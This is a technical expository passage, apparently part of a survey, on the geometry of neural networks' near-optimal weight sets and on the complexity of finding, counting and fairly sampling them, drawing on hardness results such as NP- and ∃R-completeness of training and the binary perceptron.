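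The strongest early support came from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), in which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa present three algorithms for reordering one trained network's units to match another's without changing the function it computes. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two networks. For large ResNet image classifiers, they found reorderings that gave no rise in loss along this line, and the search took seconds to minutes. One of these successes was on the CIFAR-10 dataset, according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023). The method failed on narrow networks, however, and Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that reordering is necessary but does not explain everything.

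*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker form of the conjecture for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. It shows that reordering units can bring any two zero-loss settings into the same connected piece, though the path between them need not be straight. Exchanging two units moves a solution from one piece to another, as in Nguyen's disconnected example.

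*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) later narrowed the claim for trained nonlinear networks, arguing that the existing evidence only supports connections between pairs. Network B may need one reordering to match A and another to match C. The stronger claim is that each network has a single reordering that works with all the others at once, which would put every trained network into a common arrangement. In a restricted case, the paper finds a single reordering that aligns two networks throughout their training or throughout successive rounds of pruning (deleting weights). It also finds that the barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which suggests that the stronger claim may hold under some conditions.

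Even the stronger claim would not make the set of functions finite. If A and B differed only in the order of their units, the right reordering would make B's weights identical to A's, leaving no line between them to check. A low loss along the line means that A, B and the networks between them all fit the data, but they can still give different outputs on other inputs.

### Families that symmetry does not explain

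Counting equations shows how much freedom remains after the symmetries. Each training example with a single output imposes one equation on the weights, f_θ(x_i) = y_i. With N weights and n examples, one would expect N − n dimensions of freedom. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, turns this expectation into a theorem under the following assumptions:

- The network has more weights than examples, and no two examples share an input.
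- The network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, which usually requires a smooth activation function and so excludes ordinary ReLU.
- The loss is the squared error, or another power of the absolute error with exponent at least 1.
- An arbitrarily small change to the target outputs is allowed.

The set of weights with zero loss is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension N − n, or N − cn with c outputs per example. The proof uses the map from the weights to the n errors. Setting these errors to zero gives n equations, and if they are independent at every solution, each removes one dimension. Sard's theorem guarantees that this holds for almost all targets, and when it fails, a tiny change to the targets is enough to restore it.

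The theorem allows for an empty set because some networks can't fit their data. Cooper rules this out for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and whose activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects that much narrower networks can also reach zero loss, and says that most real networks fall in that less understood range.

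The two-unit network with the single requirement f(1) = 1 gives the same count, even though it uses ReLU. Its four weights must satisfy one equation, so the solution set has three dimensions. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of them. Moving along the third changes the function when w₂ is negative, but not when w₁ and w₂ are both positive. The dimension of the solution set alone therefore isn't enough to determine how many different functions it contains.

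A network with one input, ten tanh units and an output bias has 31 weights. If it fits five examples, Cooper's theorem gives a 26-dimensional set of solutions. By Sussmann's theorem, each irreducible solution has only isolated equivalents, so any small enough move from it within that set changes the function. Keeping one representative per function therefore removes billions of copies but leaves the set 26-dimensional.

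Zhao and colleagues (2022) show how to make such a move for one training input x. They multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix, which changes the hidden layer's output at x. They then multiply the second layer's weights by a rotation and a rescaling that turn the new hidden output back into the old one. For activation functions such as the logistic function, this keeps the network's output at x exactly the same. At other inputs, the correction generally doesn't restore the old hidden output, so the network's output can change.

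Cooper's result implies that a wide enough network can fit its training data perfectly and still give any output at a new input. Suppose there are n training examples and the last hidden layer has at least n + 1 units. If we add an invented example, with any new input and any target, the network can still fit everything, so some solution to the original problem gives that target at that input. Solutions with bizarre outputs may be very rare, or training may be unable to reach them, but a complete list would have to include them.

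### Why a finite cover does not help

No list can contain every point of a 26-dimensional surface. The alternative is a finite cover, a set of points chosen so that every solution lies within a distance r of at least one of them. The volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to r^k, so covering a patch of a k-dimensional set that is one unit across takes roughly (1/r)^k balls.

For the tanh network, which has 31 weights and a 26-dimensional solution set, r = 0.1 gives about 10²⁶ balls. Checking one network per ball at a billion networks per second would take about three billion years. The rough formula underestimates the count, because a ball of radius 1 in 26 dimensions has a volume of only about 0.00047, so a cover by ordinary round balls would need at least 2 × 10²⁹ of them. A smooth network with a million weights that exactly fits ten outputs on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000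 images would have a 500,000-dimensional solution set, and its cover would need about 10^500,000 balls.

With a positive tolerance ε, the set also includes every setting close enough to an exact solution, so it has the full N dimensions, but it is thin in some of them. Cooper shows that at a typical solution with one output per example, the loss curves upwards in n directions and has zero curvature in the other N − n. For small ε, most of the cover's size still comes from those N − n directions.

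The cover is finite only if the set is bounded. Rescaling can make a ReLU network's weights arbitrarily large, so we must first limit their size or fix the scale of each unit. Either is easy to do, but neither removes the exponential growth.

A cover that only had to preserve behaviour might need far fewer networks, since many changes to the weights barely affect the function. In the extreme case, only a single output matters, and it ranges from 0 to 1 over the near-optimal set. Six networks with outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 come within 0.1 of every possible answer. But choosing those six requires already knowing the range, and the purpose of the cover was to find it.

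Spacing the networks evenly in parameter space avoids this circularity, but some behaviours change quickly between neighbouring networks. In the two-unit network with w₂ = −1, changing a₂ by 0.1 changes f(−1) by 0.1 and f(−1000) by 100. For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as whether f(−1) is positive, no spacing is fine enough, because the answer flips between a₂ = −0.001 and a₂ = 0.001. A cover is enough to answer such a question only if every listed network is far from the threshold.

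Building the cover also requires knowing where the solution set lies, which its dimension doesn't determine. For each ball in parameter space, this means either finding a near-optimal network inside it or proving that it contains none.

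## How hard it is to find one solution

Listing every near-optimal network is at least as hard as finding one. For some small networks and difficult data sets, no known algorithm can find even one in a reasonable time. But finding one is easy when the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, so the difficulty of finding a solution can't be why nobody can list all the near-optimal solutions of very wide networks.

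### The training decision problem

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, put training into this form. The input consists of:

- an architecture, meaning the units, the connections between them and each unit's activation function
- a set of training examples
- a cost function that compares the network's outputs with the targets
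- a threshold δ ≥ 0

The question is whether any weights and biases give a total cost of at most δ.

A procedure that lists near-optimal networks would answer this question. If the near-optimal set is defined by an absolute limit on the loss, we can set that limit to match δ, and the list is empty exactly when the answer is no. If the set instead contains every network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss L̂*, we can compute the loss of the first network on the list. The answer is yes if that loss is at or below the threshold, and no if it is more than ε above the threshold, because no network's loss can be more than ε below that of the listed network. If the loss is above the threshold by ε or less, the question remains open.

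The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One example is set splitting. Given some items and a collection of sets of those items, can we divide the items into two groups so that no set lies entirely in one group? A computer can check a proposed division quickly, but n items have 2^n possible divisions.

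A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, we usually give a reduction, which is a fast translation from a known NP-hard problem to the new one. If we can quickly translate every set-splitting puzzle into a training problem with the same answer, training is at least as hard as set splitting.

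### A puzzle written as training data

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988; journal version 1992) gives such a translation for a tiny network. The network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden and output units are threshold units, which output +1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some threshold and −1 otherwise.

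Suppose for now that the output unit is positive only when both hidden units are. The translation then turns a set-splitting puzzle into examples as follows:

1. The point with every input at 0 is a positive example.
2. For each item, the point with a 1 in that item's position and 0 elsewhere is a negative example.
3. For each set, the point with a 1 in the position of each of its items is a positive example.

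With three items and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting items 1 and 3 in one group and item 2 in the other splits both sets. This division gives us the weights. The first hidden unit computes −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ with a threshold of −½. It rejects (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the sum is −1, and accepts the other four examples. The second computes 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ with the same threshold and rejects only (0, 1, 0). The network therefore classifies all six examples correctly.

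Conversely, any weights that fit the examples give a valid division. An item goes in group 1 if the first hidden unit rejects its point, and in group 2 otherwise. Suppose items 1 and 2 were both in group 1. The first unit accepts the all-zero point, so its threshold is negative. It rejects the points for items 1 and 2, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ are each at or below that threshold. Because the threshold is negative, the sum of the two weights is below it, and the unit also rejects (1, 1, 0). But that point is a positive example, so the weights would not fit the examples. The second unit rejects every item in group 2, so the same argument rules out a set that lies entirely in that group.

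If we add the set {1, 3}, two of the three items must share a group, so no division works and no weights fit the examples. Blum and Rivest add three more inputs and six more examples to exclude other rules for the output unit. A fast and reliable training algorithm for this three-unit network would therefore let us solve every set-splitting puzzle quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) points out that this proof does not obviously carry over to ReLUs, and gives a separate proof that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard. According to the survey of earlier results in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023), deciding whether the data can be fitted perfectly is easy with one ReLU but NP-hard with two or more.

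### From discrete choices to real numbers

Training a neural network can be harder than any problem in NP because the weights are real numbers, whereas a set-splitting solution is a list of yes-or-no choices.

The class ∃R, short for the existential theory of the reals, captures the extra difficulty. Its defining problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. ∃R contains NP because polynomials can express yes-or-no choices. For example, the only solutions of x² = x are 0 and 1. Most researchers believe ∃R is strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

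A computer can solve a small NP-complete problem by trying every candidate solution, but it cannot do this for an ∃R-complete problem, whose candidates form a continuum. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A fairly short system of polynomial inequalities can express the problem, yet the best bounds they cite only place the smallest square's side length between about 3.79 and 3.88.

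They prove that the training decision problem is ∃R-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in ∃R and also belongs to the class. Their starting point is systems that contain only the equations x + y = z and xy = 1, which are already ∃R-complete. They turn the variables into weights of a network with one hidden layer, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged:

- **Products.** An input of 1 reaches the output through one hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a. A target of 1 then forces aw = 1, the same equation as in the one-unit network of the first section.
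- **Sums.** Inputs of 1 reach the output through three hidden units whose outgoing weights are all 1. A target of 0 then forces the three incoming weights to add up to zero.

Further training examples create the values −x, 1/x and −1/x for each variable x, and fix the helper weights. The network can fit all the data with zero error if and only if the original equations have a solution.

This proof needs a carefully chosen architecture with many connections missing. If every connection were present, the network would compute a product of matrices, and standard regression formulas would give the best weights directly. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits Zhang with a related result from 1992, for networks in which some weights are fixed in advance.

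In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) removed the dependence on missing connections. Their network is fully connected, with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs. Many different weight settings compute the same function, so they could not use the weights as variables and used the shape of the function instead.

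With one input, each ReLU adds a single kink to the network's graph. Bertschinger and colleagues place examples so that fitting them with only four kinks determines the whole function except the slope of one segment. That slope represents a variable. With a second input, the segment becomes a strip across the plane. Where several strips cross, one example fixes the sum of their contributions, which gives equations such as x + y = z. The equation xy = 1 requires a second output. Both outputs use the same hidden units, so their kinks lie in the same places, which creates a nonlinear relation between two slopes.

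With a single output, the problem is in NP, but Froese and Hertrich prove that it is still NP-hard, even with two inputs and a target error of zero. Their proof also uses strips, but each strip represents a choice from a finite list of directions, whereas Bertschinger and colleagues use slopes that can take a continuous range of values.

### Solutions that need irrational weights

The equations y + y = x and xy = 1 together give 2y² = 1, so y is 1/√2 or −1/√2, both of which are irrational. Training data can encode such equations, so some data sets made up of rational numbers can be fit perfectly only with irrational weights.

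Bertschinger and colleagues prove this for every algebraic number (any root of a polynomial with integer coefficients) and call the property algebraic universality. For √2, there is a training problem that a network can solve exactly with weights of the form p + q√2, where p and q are rational, but not with rational weights alone. A computer that stores weights as finite-precision numbers cannot represent any member of R(0) for that problem, because it would need to handle √2 as a symbol.

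Even rational solutions can be too long to write down. Starting with 2 and squaring 20 times takes only 20 short equations, but the result has 315,653 digits, and each further squaring doubles the length.

Any positive tolerance ε removes the problem of irrational weights. With ReLU units and squared error, the loss changes continuously with the weights, so rounding an exact solution finely enough keeps the loss within ε of the minimum. R(ε) therefore contains networks with rational weights. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest that a modest number of digits may be enough, which could place approximate training in NP, but they know of no proof.

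*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies whether a network can reach the threshold with rational weights whose total bit length is polynomial in the size of the problem. For ReLU networks of any depth, this version is NP-complete, so limiting precision takes training from ∃R down to NP but does not make it easy. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree two or more, the problem becomes #P-hard, at least for a specially designed loss function.

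### How much a tolerance helps

A tolerance accepts networks with error slightly above the minimum, but a positive error threshold does not always do so. Suppose we add two examples with the same input and the targets 0 and 2. The best output for both is 1, which adds exactly 2 to the total squared error. If we place this input where it does not interfere with the other examples, requiring a total error of at most 2 is the same as requiring a perfect fit to the rest. This is why the hardness proofs work for thresholds above zero.

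Whether that makes the problem easier depends on the size of ε:

- For threshold units, the natural loss is the share of misclassified examples, which is always a multiple of 1/n. A tolerance below 1/n therefore changes nothing in Blum and Rivest's problem.
- They also cite an earlier result by Judd, for a different and less regular class of networks. It remains NP-complete to decide whether the network can classify just two-thirds of the examples correctly.
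- Froese and Hertrich's proof rules out fast algorithms that guarantee a loss within any fixed multiple of the minimum (unless P = NP). When the minimum is zero, every multiple of it is zero too. They leave open what happens if the algorithm may exceed the minimum by a fixed amount.
- Goel, Klivans and colleagues study that case for a single ReLU in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020). Under standard-looking but unproven hardness assumptions, the time to find a ReLU within ε of the best must grow exponentially in 1/ε². Halving ε then multiplies the exponent by four.

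The problem is manageable when the network has few units and the tolerance ε is loose. If the inputs and weights have length at most one, *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* gives an algorithm for k ReLUs whose running time is exponential in a power of k/ε but polynomial in the size of the data. For general architectures, Abrahamsen and colleagues say they do not know whether finding weights within ε of the minimum is hard.

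### Small networks that a computer can search completely

In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Arora, Basu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the exact minimum for networks with one hidden layer of w ReLUs, d inputs and one output. It requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, such as squared error, and works as follows:

1. Rescale each unit so that its outgoing weight is +1 or −1, and try all 2^w combinations of signs.
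2. For each unit, choose which examples activate it. A flat boundary must separate these examples from the others, so n examples allow only about n^d choices per unit.
3. Once these choices are fixed, every output on the training data is linear in the remaining weights. Find their best values by solving a convex problem.
4. Keep the best result over all the choices.

This is a global certificate, which a local search can't provide. It could also describe the near-optimal set, because the rescaled near-optimal weights form a convex region for each combination of choices.

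For a network with d inputs and w hidden units trained on n examples, finding one solution by exhaustive search means solving about 2^w·n^(dw) convex problems. This number is polynomial in n only if d and w are fixed. With two inputs, three hidden units and 1,000 examples, it is about 8 × 10¹⁸. Solving that many problems at a billion per second would take about 250 years.

Arora and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm exists when only the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and Hertrich show that none exists even for two inputs, unless P = NP. Fixing only the number of hidden units isn't enough either. They show that even for fitting data perfectly with four ReLUs, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, under a widely used assumption about how hard logic puzzles are to solve.

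In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) extend the algorithm to deeper networks of fixed size in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They also replace an incomplete step in the original argument for enumerating the choices in step 2. They call the question wide open for deep ReLU networks of fixed size in general.

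One way around this hardness is to copy each hidden unit once for every connection that leaves it. The larger network can compute everything the original could, and a known algorithm can train it in polynomial time. But copies of the same unit can take different weights, so the larger network has a different set of near-optimal solutions, and a result about one set may not hold for the other. Looking for the smallest suitable architecture does not avoid the difficulty either, because *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of neurons is NP-hard.

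Bertschinger and colleagues note that nobody knows whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide the exact training problem for networks with activation functions such as the logistic function.

### Why large networks are easier

These NP-hardness results are consistent with the fact that engineers train networks with billions of weights every day, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that no fast algorithm succeeds on every data set (unless P = NP), and the data sets in the proofs are constructed to encode other hard problems. Photographs and text may be much easier to fit.

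The difficulty can also come from the match between data and architecture. Blum and Rivest consider a variant of their network whose output unit computes XOR, and training it is also NP-complete. A single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that this network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

Extra units can remove the difficulty. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with one hidden layer and at least as many ReLUs as examples can fit the data exactly if no input appears with two different targets. The answer to the decision problem is then always yes, and simple arithmetic produces the weights.

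Suppose a network has one input and must output 1, 0 and 2 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Use the units max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), with outgoing weights a₁, a₂ and a₃. Only the first unit is active at x = 1, so a₁ = 1. At x = 2 the output is 2a₁ + a₂, so a₂ = −2. At x = 3 it is 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃, so a₃ = 3. Each new unit is inactive on all the earlier examples, so adding it doesn't change their outputs. With many inputs, we can first project the examples onto a line where no two coincide, then do the same.

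Nobody trains networks this way, but gradient descent also has guarantees when the network is wide enough. Du and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues both proved in 2019 that, for sufficiently wide networks, gradient descent from random starting weights drives the training loss to zero. The core of the argument concerns the list r of the network's errors on the n examples. With squared error, a small step of size η changes r to roughly

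r − ηHr

where H is an n × n matrix that records how much a weight change made to correct one example also moves the output on another. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive λ, each sufficiently small step reduces the size of r by a factor of about 1 − ηλ or better. In a very wide network the individual weights barely move during training, so H barely changes and the errors keep shrinking. The widths in these proofs are far larger than those in practical use.

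Most practical networks lie between the two extremes. They have more weights than examples, but their layers have fewer units than the proofs require, so the evidence that they are easy to train comes mainly from experience. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, for example, a few spare units were enough to stop training from getting stuck.

Training can also show only that the answer to the decision problem is yes, by finding a network with a loss below the threshold. A failed run doesn't prove that the answer is no. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that solvers for NP-complete problems, unlike gradient descent, can certify a "no". This matters when the final loss is well above zero, as it usually is for language models, because without a lower bound on L̂*, nobody can tell whether the trained network belongs to R(ε) for a small ε.

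A network with zero loss is certainly in the near-optimal set, and in very wide networks simple arithmetic also produces the solutions with bizarre outputs mentioned in the previous section. For example, adding the unit max(0, x − 3) with an outgoing weight of 96 to the three-unit network above makes its output at x = 4 equal to 100 without changing its outputs on the three training examples. Finding near-optimal solutions for very wide networks therefore takes little computation, and the obstacles to listing them all are the size of the set and the difficulty of counting its members or sampling them fairly.

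## Why counting and fair sampling stay hard when finding is easy

A fast way to find one near-optimal network does not give a fast way to count them all or to choose one fairly. Theorists have shown this gap in several problems simpler than training a network. The problem closest to a neural network has a single unit whose weights are each +1 or −1. The fast algorithms that solve it appear to find only rare, atypical solutions.

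### Counting solutions that are easy to find

Suppose n workers must fill n jobs, and each worker can do only some of them. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job they can do. A computer can find one quickly by assigning workers one at a time. When all the jobs a worker can do are taken, the computer looks for a chain of reassignments that frees one of them. If no such chain exists, there is no perfect matching.

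We can count the perfect matchings using a table with a 1 in row i and column j if worker i can do job j, and a 0 otherwise. Each of the n! ways to assign the jobs picks one entry from every row and column, and the product of these entries is 1 if the assignment is a perfect matching and 0 otherwise. The sum of all n! products, called the table's permanent, is therefore the number of perfect matchings. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the terms. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the permanent.

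The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that counting perfect matchings is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also let us solve every problem in NP quickly, because a count above zero means a solution exists. Counting the near-optimal settings of a network with 32-bit weights is in #P, because a computer can check a setting by computing its training loss.

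*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves a #P-completeness result closer to machine learning. In the systems it studies, a neural network recognises concepts in its input, and fixed logical rules connect those concepts to the answer. A reasoning shortcut is an unintended assignment of concepts that still satisfies every rule.

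In the simplest example, a network must label images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each label once. The labels for the 0 and 3 images must add up to 3, and so must the labels for the 1 and 2 images. The 0 image can take any of the four labels. That choice fixes the label of the 3 image and leaves two options for the 1 image. Eight labellings therefore satisfy the rules, and seven of them are shortcuts.

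Finding one valid labelling is trivial here because the intended one is given. But deciding whether it is the only labelling that satisfies the rules is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. The proof turns any logical formula into a set of rules whose shortcuts correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions, so counting the shortcuts also counts the solutions.

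These are worst-case results. On eight benchmark tasks, a logic solver finished in about half a second or less. When each label could be used only once, the solver showed that two tasks had no shortcuts, but it stopped at its limit of 10,000 on two driving tasks. The theorem also applies only to systems with explicit rules. It is about counting labellings, and many different weight settings could produce the same labelling.

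Other #P-hardness results about neural networks concern counting things other than the networks that fit the data. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is #P-hard to count the inputs on which a given network has a given property. The network is fixed and the inputs vary, so this limits what we can learn about one trained network. Results about counting linear regions also concern a fixed ReLU network.

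### From counting to sampling and back

An approximate count would be enough for most purposes, and #P-completeness doesn't rule one out. In 2004 Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found a fast randomised algorithm that estimates the number of perfect matchings to within any chosen percentage.

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast algorithm for approximately counting a problem's solutions gives a fast algorithm for sampling them with nearly equal probability, and vice versa. This holds for self-reducible problems, in which fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Satisfying a logical formula is one such problem, because setting a variable to true or false leaves a shorter formula.

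For example, take three weights that are each +1 or −1 and must have a positive sum. If we can sample the solutions fairly, we can also count them:

1. About ¾ of the samples have w₁ = 1.
2. With w₁ fixed at 1, about ⅔ of new samples have w₂ = 1.
3. With w₂ fixed at 1 as well, about half have w₃ = 1.

The solution (1, 1, 1) therefore makes up ¾ × ⅔ × ½ = ¼ of the total, so there are four solutions. Conversely, we can use counts to sample fairly. Since three of the four solutions have w₁ = 1, we set w₁ = 1 with probability ¾, then choose w₂ and w₃ in the same way.

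Jerrum and colleagues also showed that fair sampling can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Their example is a network of one-way streets, where a computer can quickly find a cycle, a route that returns to its start without visiting any other junction twice. But deciding whether such a route can pass through every junction is NP-complete.

Suppose we replace each street between ten junctions with a chain of 30 short stages, each offering two lanes. Every street now has 2^30 versions, or about a billion. A full tour, meaning a cycle through all ten junctions, becomes 2^300 cycles. The ten junctions allow at most 749,193 shorter cycles, and each becomes at most 2^270, so together they make up less than 0.1% of 2^300. If a full tour exists, a fair sample will almost certainly be one. A fast fair sampler would therefore solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a full tour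 exists, even though finding some cycle remains easy.

A sufficiently flexible method of finding solutions can also count them approximately. Baluta and colleagues describe the standard technique, which divides the solutions at random into small buckets, lists the solutions in one bucket with a logic solver, and multiplies their number by the number of buckets. They used it to count inputs for networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of 1,056 problems within 24 hours each.

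In principle we could fix the data and vary the weights instead. The solver would then have to find near-optimal weights inside a randomly chosen bucket, which adds arbitrary constraints to the training problem. Gradient descent and the arithmetic construction for wide networks can't do this, because they don't let us control which solution they find.

### Volume in place of a number

Real-valued weights give an uncountable set of solutions, so we must either fix a precision and count the solutions at that precision, or measure the set's volume. Computing a volume exactly is #P-hard even for convex sets. But in 1991 Dyer, Frieze and Kannan published a randomised algorithm that approximates the volume of a convex set in polynomial time, using little more than a test of whether a given point is in the set.

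Their method starts from a small ball of known volume inside the set and expands it in stages until it covers the whole set. At each stage a random walk produces nearly uniform points, and the fraction that fall inside the previous stage gives the ratio of the two volumes. Multiplying the ratios gives the total, just as in the example with three weights.

The near-optimal set of a neural network has the same kind of test, because we can compute the loss at any θ, but we have no guarantee that the random walk will reach every part of the set. Unlike a convex set, a non-convex one can consist of two large regions joined by a thin corridor. For example, two cubes with sides of length 1 in 20 dimensions could be joined by a corridor 0.1 wide in each of the 19 directions across it. The opening takes up 10^−19 of a cube's face, so a walk that starts in one cube will almost never enter the other,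 and the estimate will miss half the volume. The low-loss paths between trained networks show that such regions can be connected, but they don't show how wide the connections are.

Arora and colleagues' exhaustive algorithm could divide the near-optimal set into convex regions, but the number of regions grows so quickly that this only helps for very small networks. The guarantee for convex sets therefore doesn't apply to the wide networks used in practice, though this doesn't prove that the volume of their near-optimal sets is hard to approximate.

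### One unit with binary weights

El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024), in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, study a model in which theorists can compare finding, counting and sampling directly. The symmetric binary perceptron has one unit with n weights x₁, …, x_n, each +1 or −1. The data consist of m = αn random vectors g₁, …, g_m, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight setting x is a solution if

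|g_a·x| ≤ κ√n for every a from 1 to m

The constraint density α is the number of conditions per weight, and κ sets how strict each condition is. The ordinary binary perceptron instead requires g_a·x ≥ κ√n, which at κ = 0 means classifying αn random examples correctly. If the loss is the share of conditions that x violates and solutions exist, they are the near-optimal set at ε = 0.

For any fixed x, the quantity g_a·x/√n is itself a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It satisfies one condition with probability p(κ), the chance that such a number lies between −κ and κ. The conditions are independent and there are 2^n possible settings, so the expected number of solutions is

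2^n·p(κ)^(αn)

This equals 1 at the density

α_SAT(κ) = −log 2 / log p(κ)

As n grows, the probability that a solution exists tends to 1 below this density and to 0 above it. For κ = 1, p(κ) is about 0.683 and α_SAT is about 1.82. With α = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the expected number of solutions is about 1.4 × 10^218. They are a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 settings, so finding one by random draws would take about 10^83 attempts.

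For random data at any density below α_SAT, this formula almost always matches the actual number of solutions to within a factor that grows only polynomially with n. Perkins and Xu proved this in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021), assuming a numerical condition that Abbe, Li and Sly later verified. Approximate counting is therefore easy in this case.

### Isolated solutions and rare clusters

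At every positive density below α_SAT, all but an exponentially small fraction of solutions are isolated. To get from an isolated solution to any other solution, we must flip a number of weights proportional to n.

Typical solutions are isolated because they must satisfy so many conditions. Flipping one weight changes every sum g_a·x slightly, and any sum close to its limit may cross it. With a million weights, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, a typical solution has a probability of about 10^−123 of remaining valid after one given flip. The expected number of other solutions within 1,000 flips is about 10^−117. But this isolation requires a large n. For 1,000 weights, the same calculation gives an average of 0.12 other solutions one flip away and 1.4 two flips away, so typical solutions of that size aren't isolated in any useful sense.

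Physicists first described this geometry for the ordinary binary perceptron. In *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, Huang and Kabashima (2014) estimated how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often accurate but isn't a proof. They found a gap around the typical solution that widens as the density rises, and concluded that this gap explains why search methods that change a few weights at a time slow down and fail.

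Some fast algorithms nevertheless find solutions. Perkins and Xu recount that Braunstein and Zecchina did so at positive densities in 2006 with a simple message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight. To explain this success, Baldassi and colleagues proposed in 2015 that algorithms find the tiny fraction of solutions that belong to large clusters of neighbouring solutions. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) shows that these rare clusters do appear in the standard physics calculation, and suggests why earlier studies missed them.

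Proofs for the symmetric perceptron now support this explanation at low densities. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2025) reports that Abbe, Li and Sly showed that polynomial-time algorithms find solutions in the rare clustered part of the set.

This matters when we try to learn about all solutions from the ones an algorithm finds. Suppose we ran such an algorithm a thousand times and checked whether each solution it found had another solution nearby. They all would, even though almost all solutions have no other solution nearby.

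### Why stable algorithms cannot sample fairly

The success of these algorithms leaves open whether a better one could sample typical solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik prove that two broad classes of algorithms can't, at any positive density below α_SAT. The first class consists of stable algorithms, whose output changes very little when the data change very little. The argument compares how fair samples and the algorithm's output respond to a tiny change in the data:

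1. **Change the data slightly.** Let G be the table of all the data, and G′ a new table drawn independently in the same way. Replace G with G_t = tG + √(1 − t²)·G′, where t is just below 1. The new table has the same distribution as the old one.
2. **The old solution stops working.** Each condition that a random solution x satisfied now fails with a probability of at least c√(1 − t), for some constant c. The chance that all αn conditions still hold is at most (1 − c√(1 − t))^(αn), which tends to zero if n√(1 − t) is at least a large enough multiple of log n.
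3. **No other solution is close.** The old solution was isolated, and changing the data doesn't make nearby settings more likely to fit. With high probability, every solution for G_t is therefore more than δn flips from x, where δ is a positive constant.
4. **Fair samples must move far.** However we pair random solutions for G with random solutions for G_t, the two members of a pair differ on average in a number of weights proportional to n.
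5. **A stable algorithm's output stays close.** If its output were close to a fair sample for both G and G_t, fair samples for the two tables would also be close to each other, which step 4 rules out.

The change to the data can be extremely small. With a million weights, κ = 1, α = 0.5 and 1 − t = 10^−8, each number in the table changes by about 0.014% of its typical size. The old solution then has about a two-in-a-billion chance of remaining valid, and the nearest new solution is almost certainly more than 1,000 flips away.

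For these calculations, El Alaoui and Gamarnik choose a solution first and then generate random data that it fits. This favours data sets with many solutions. Their conclusion also holds for ordinary random data because the number of solutions is almost always close to its expected value.

Many iterative methods are stable when they run for a fixed number of steps. Methods that choose the weights one at a time are also stable, as long as their probability estimates change smoothly with the data. The second class of algorithms consists of logic circuits with few layers. They can have either polynomially many gates and a depth of up to a small multiple of log n / log log n, or a fixed depth and many more gates. The proof shows that these circuits are also stable on average when the data are random signs.

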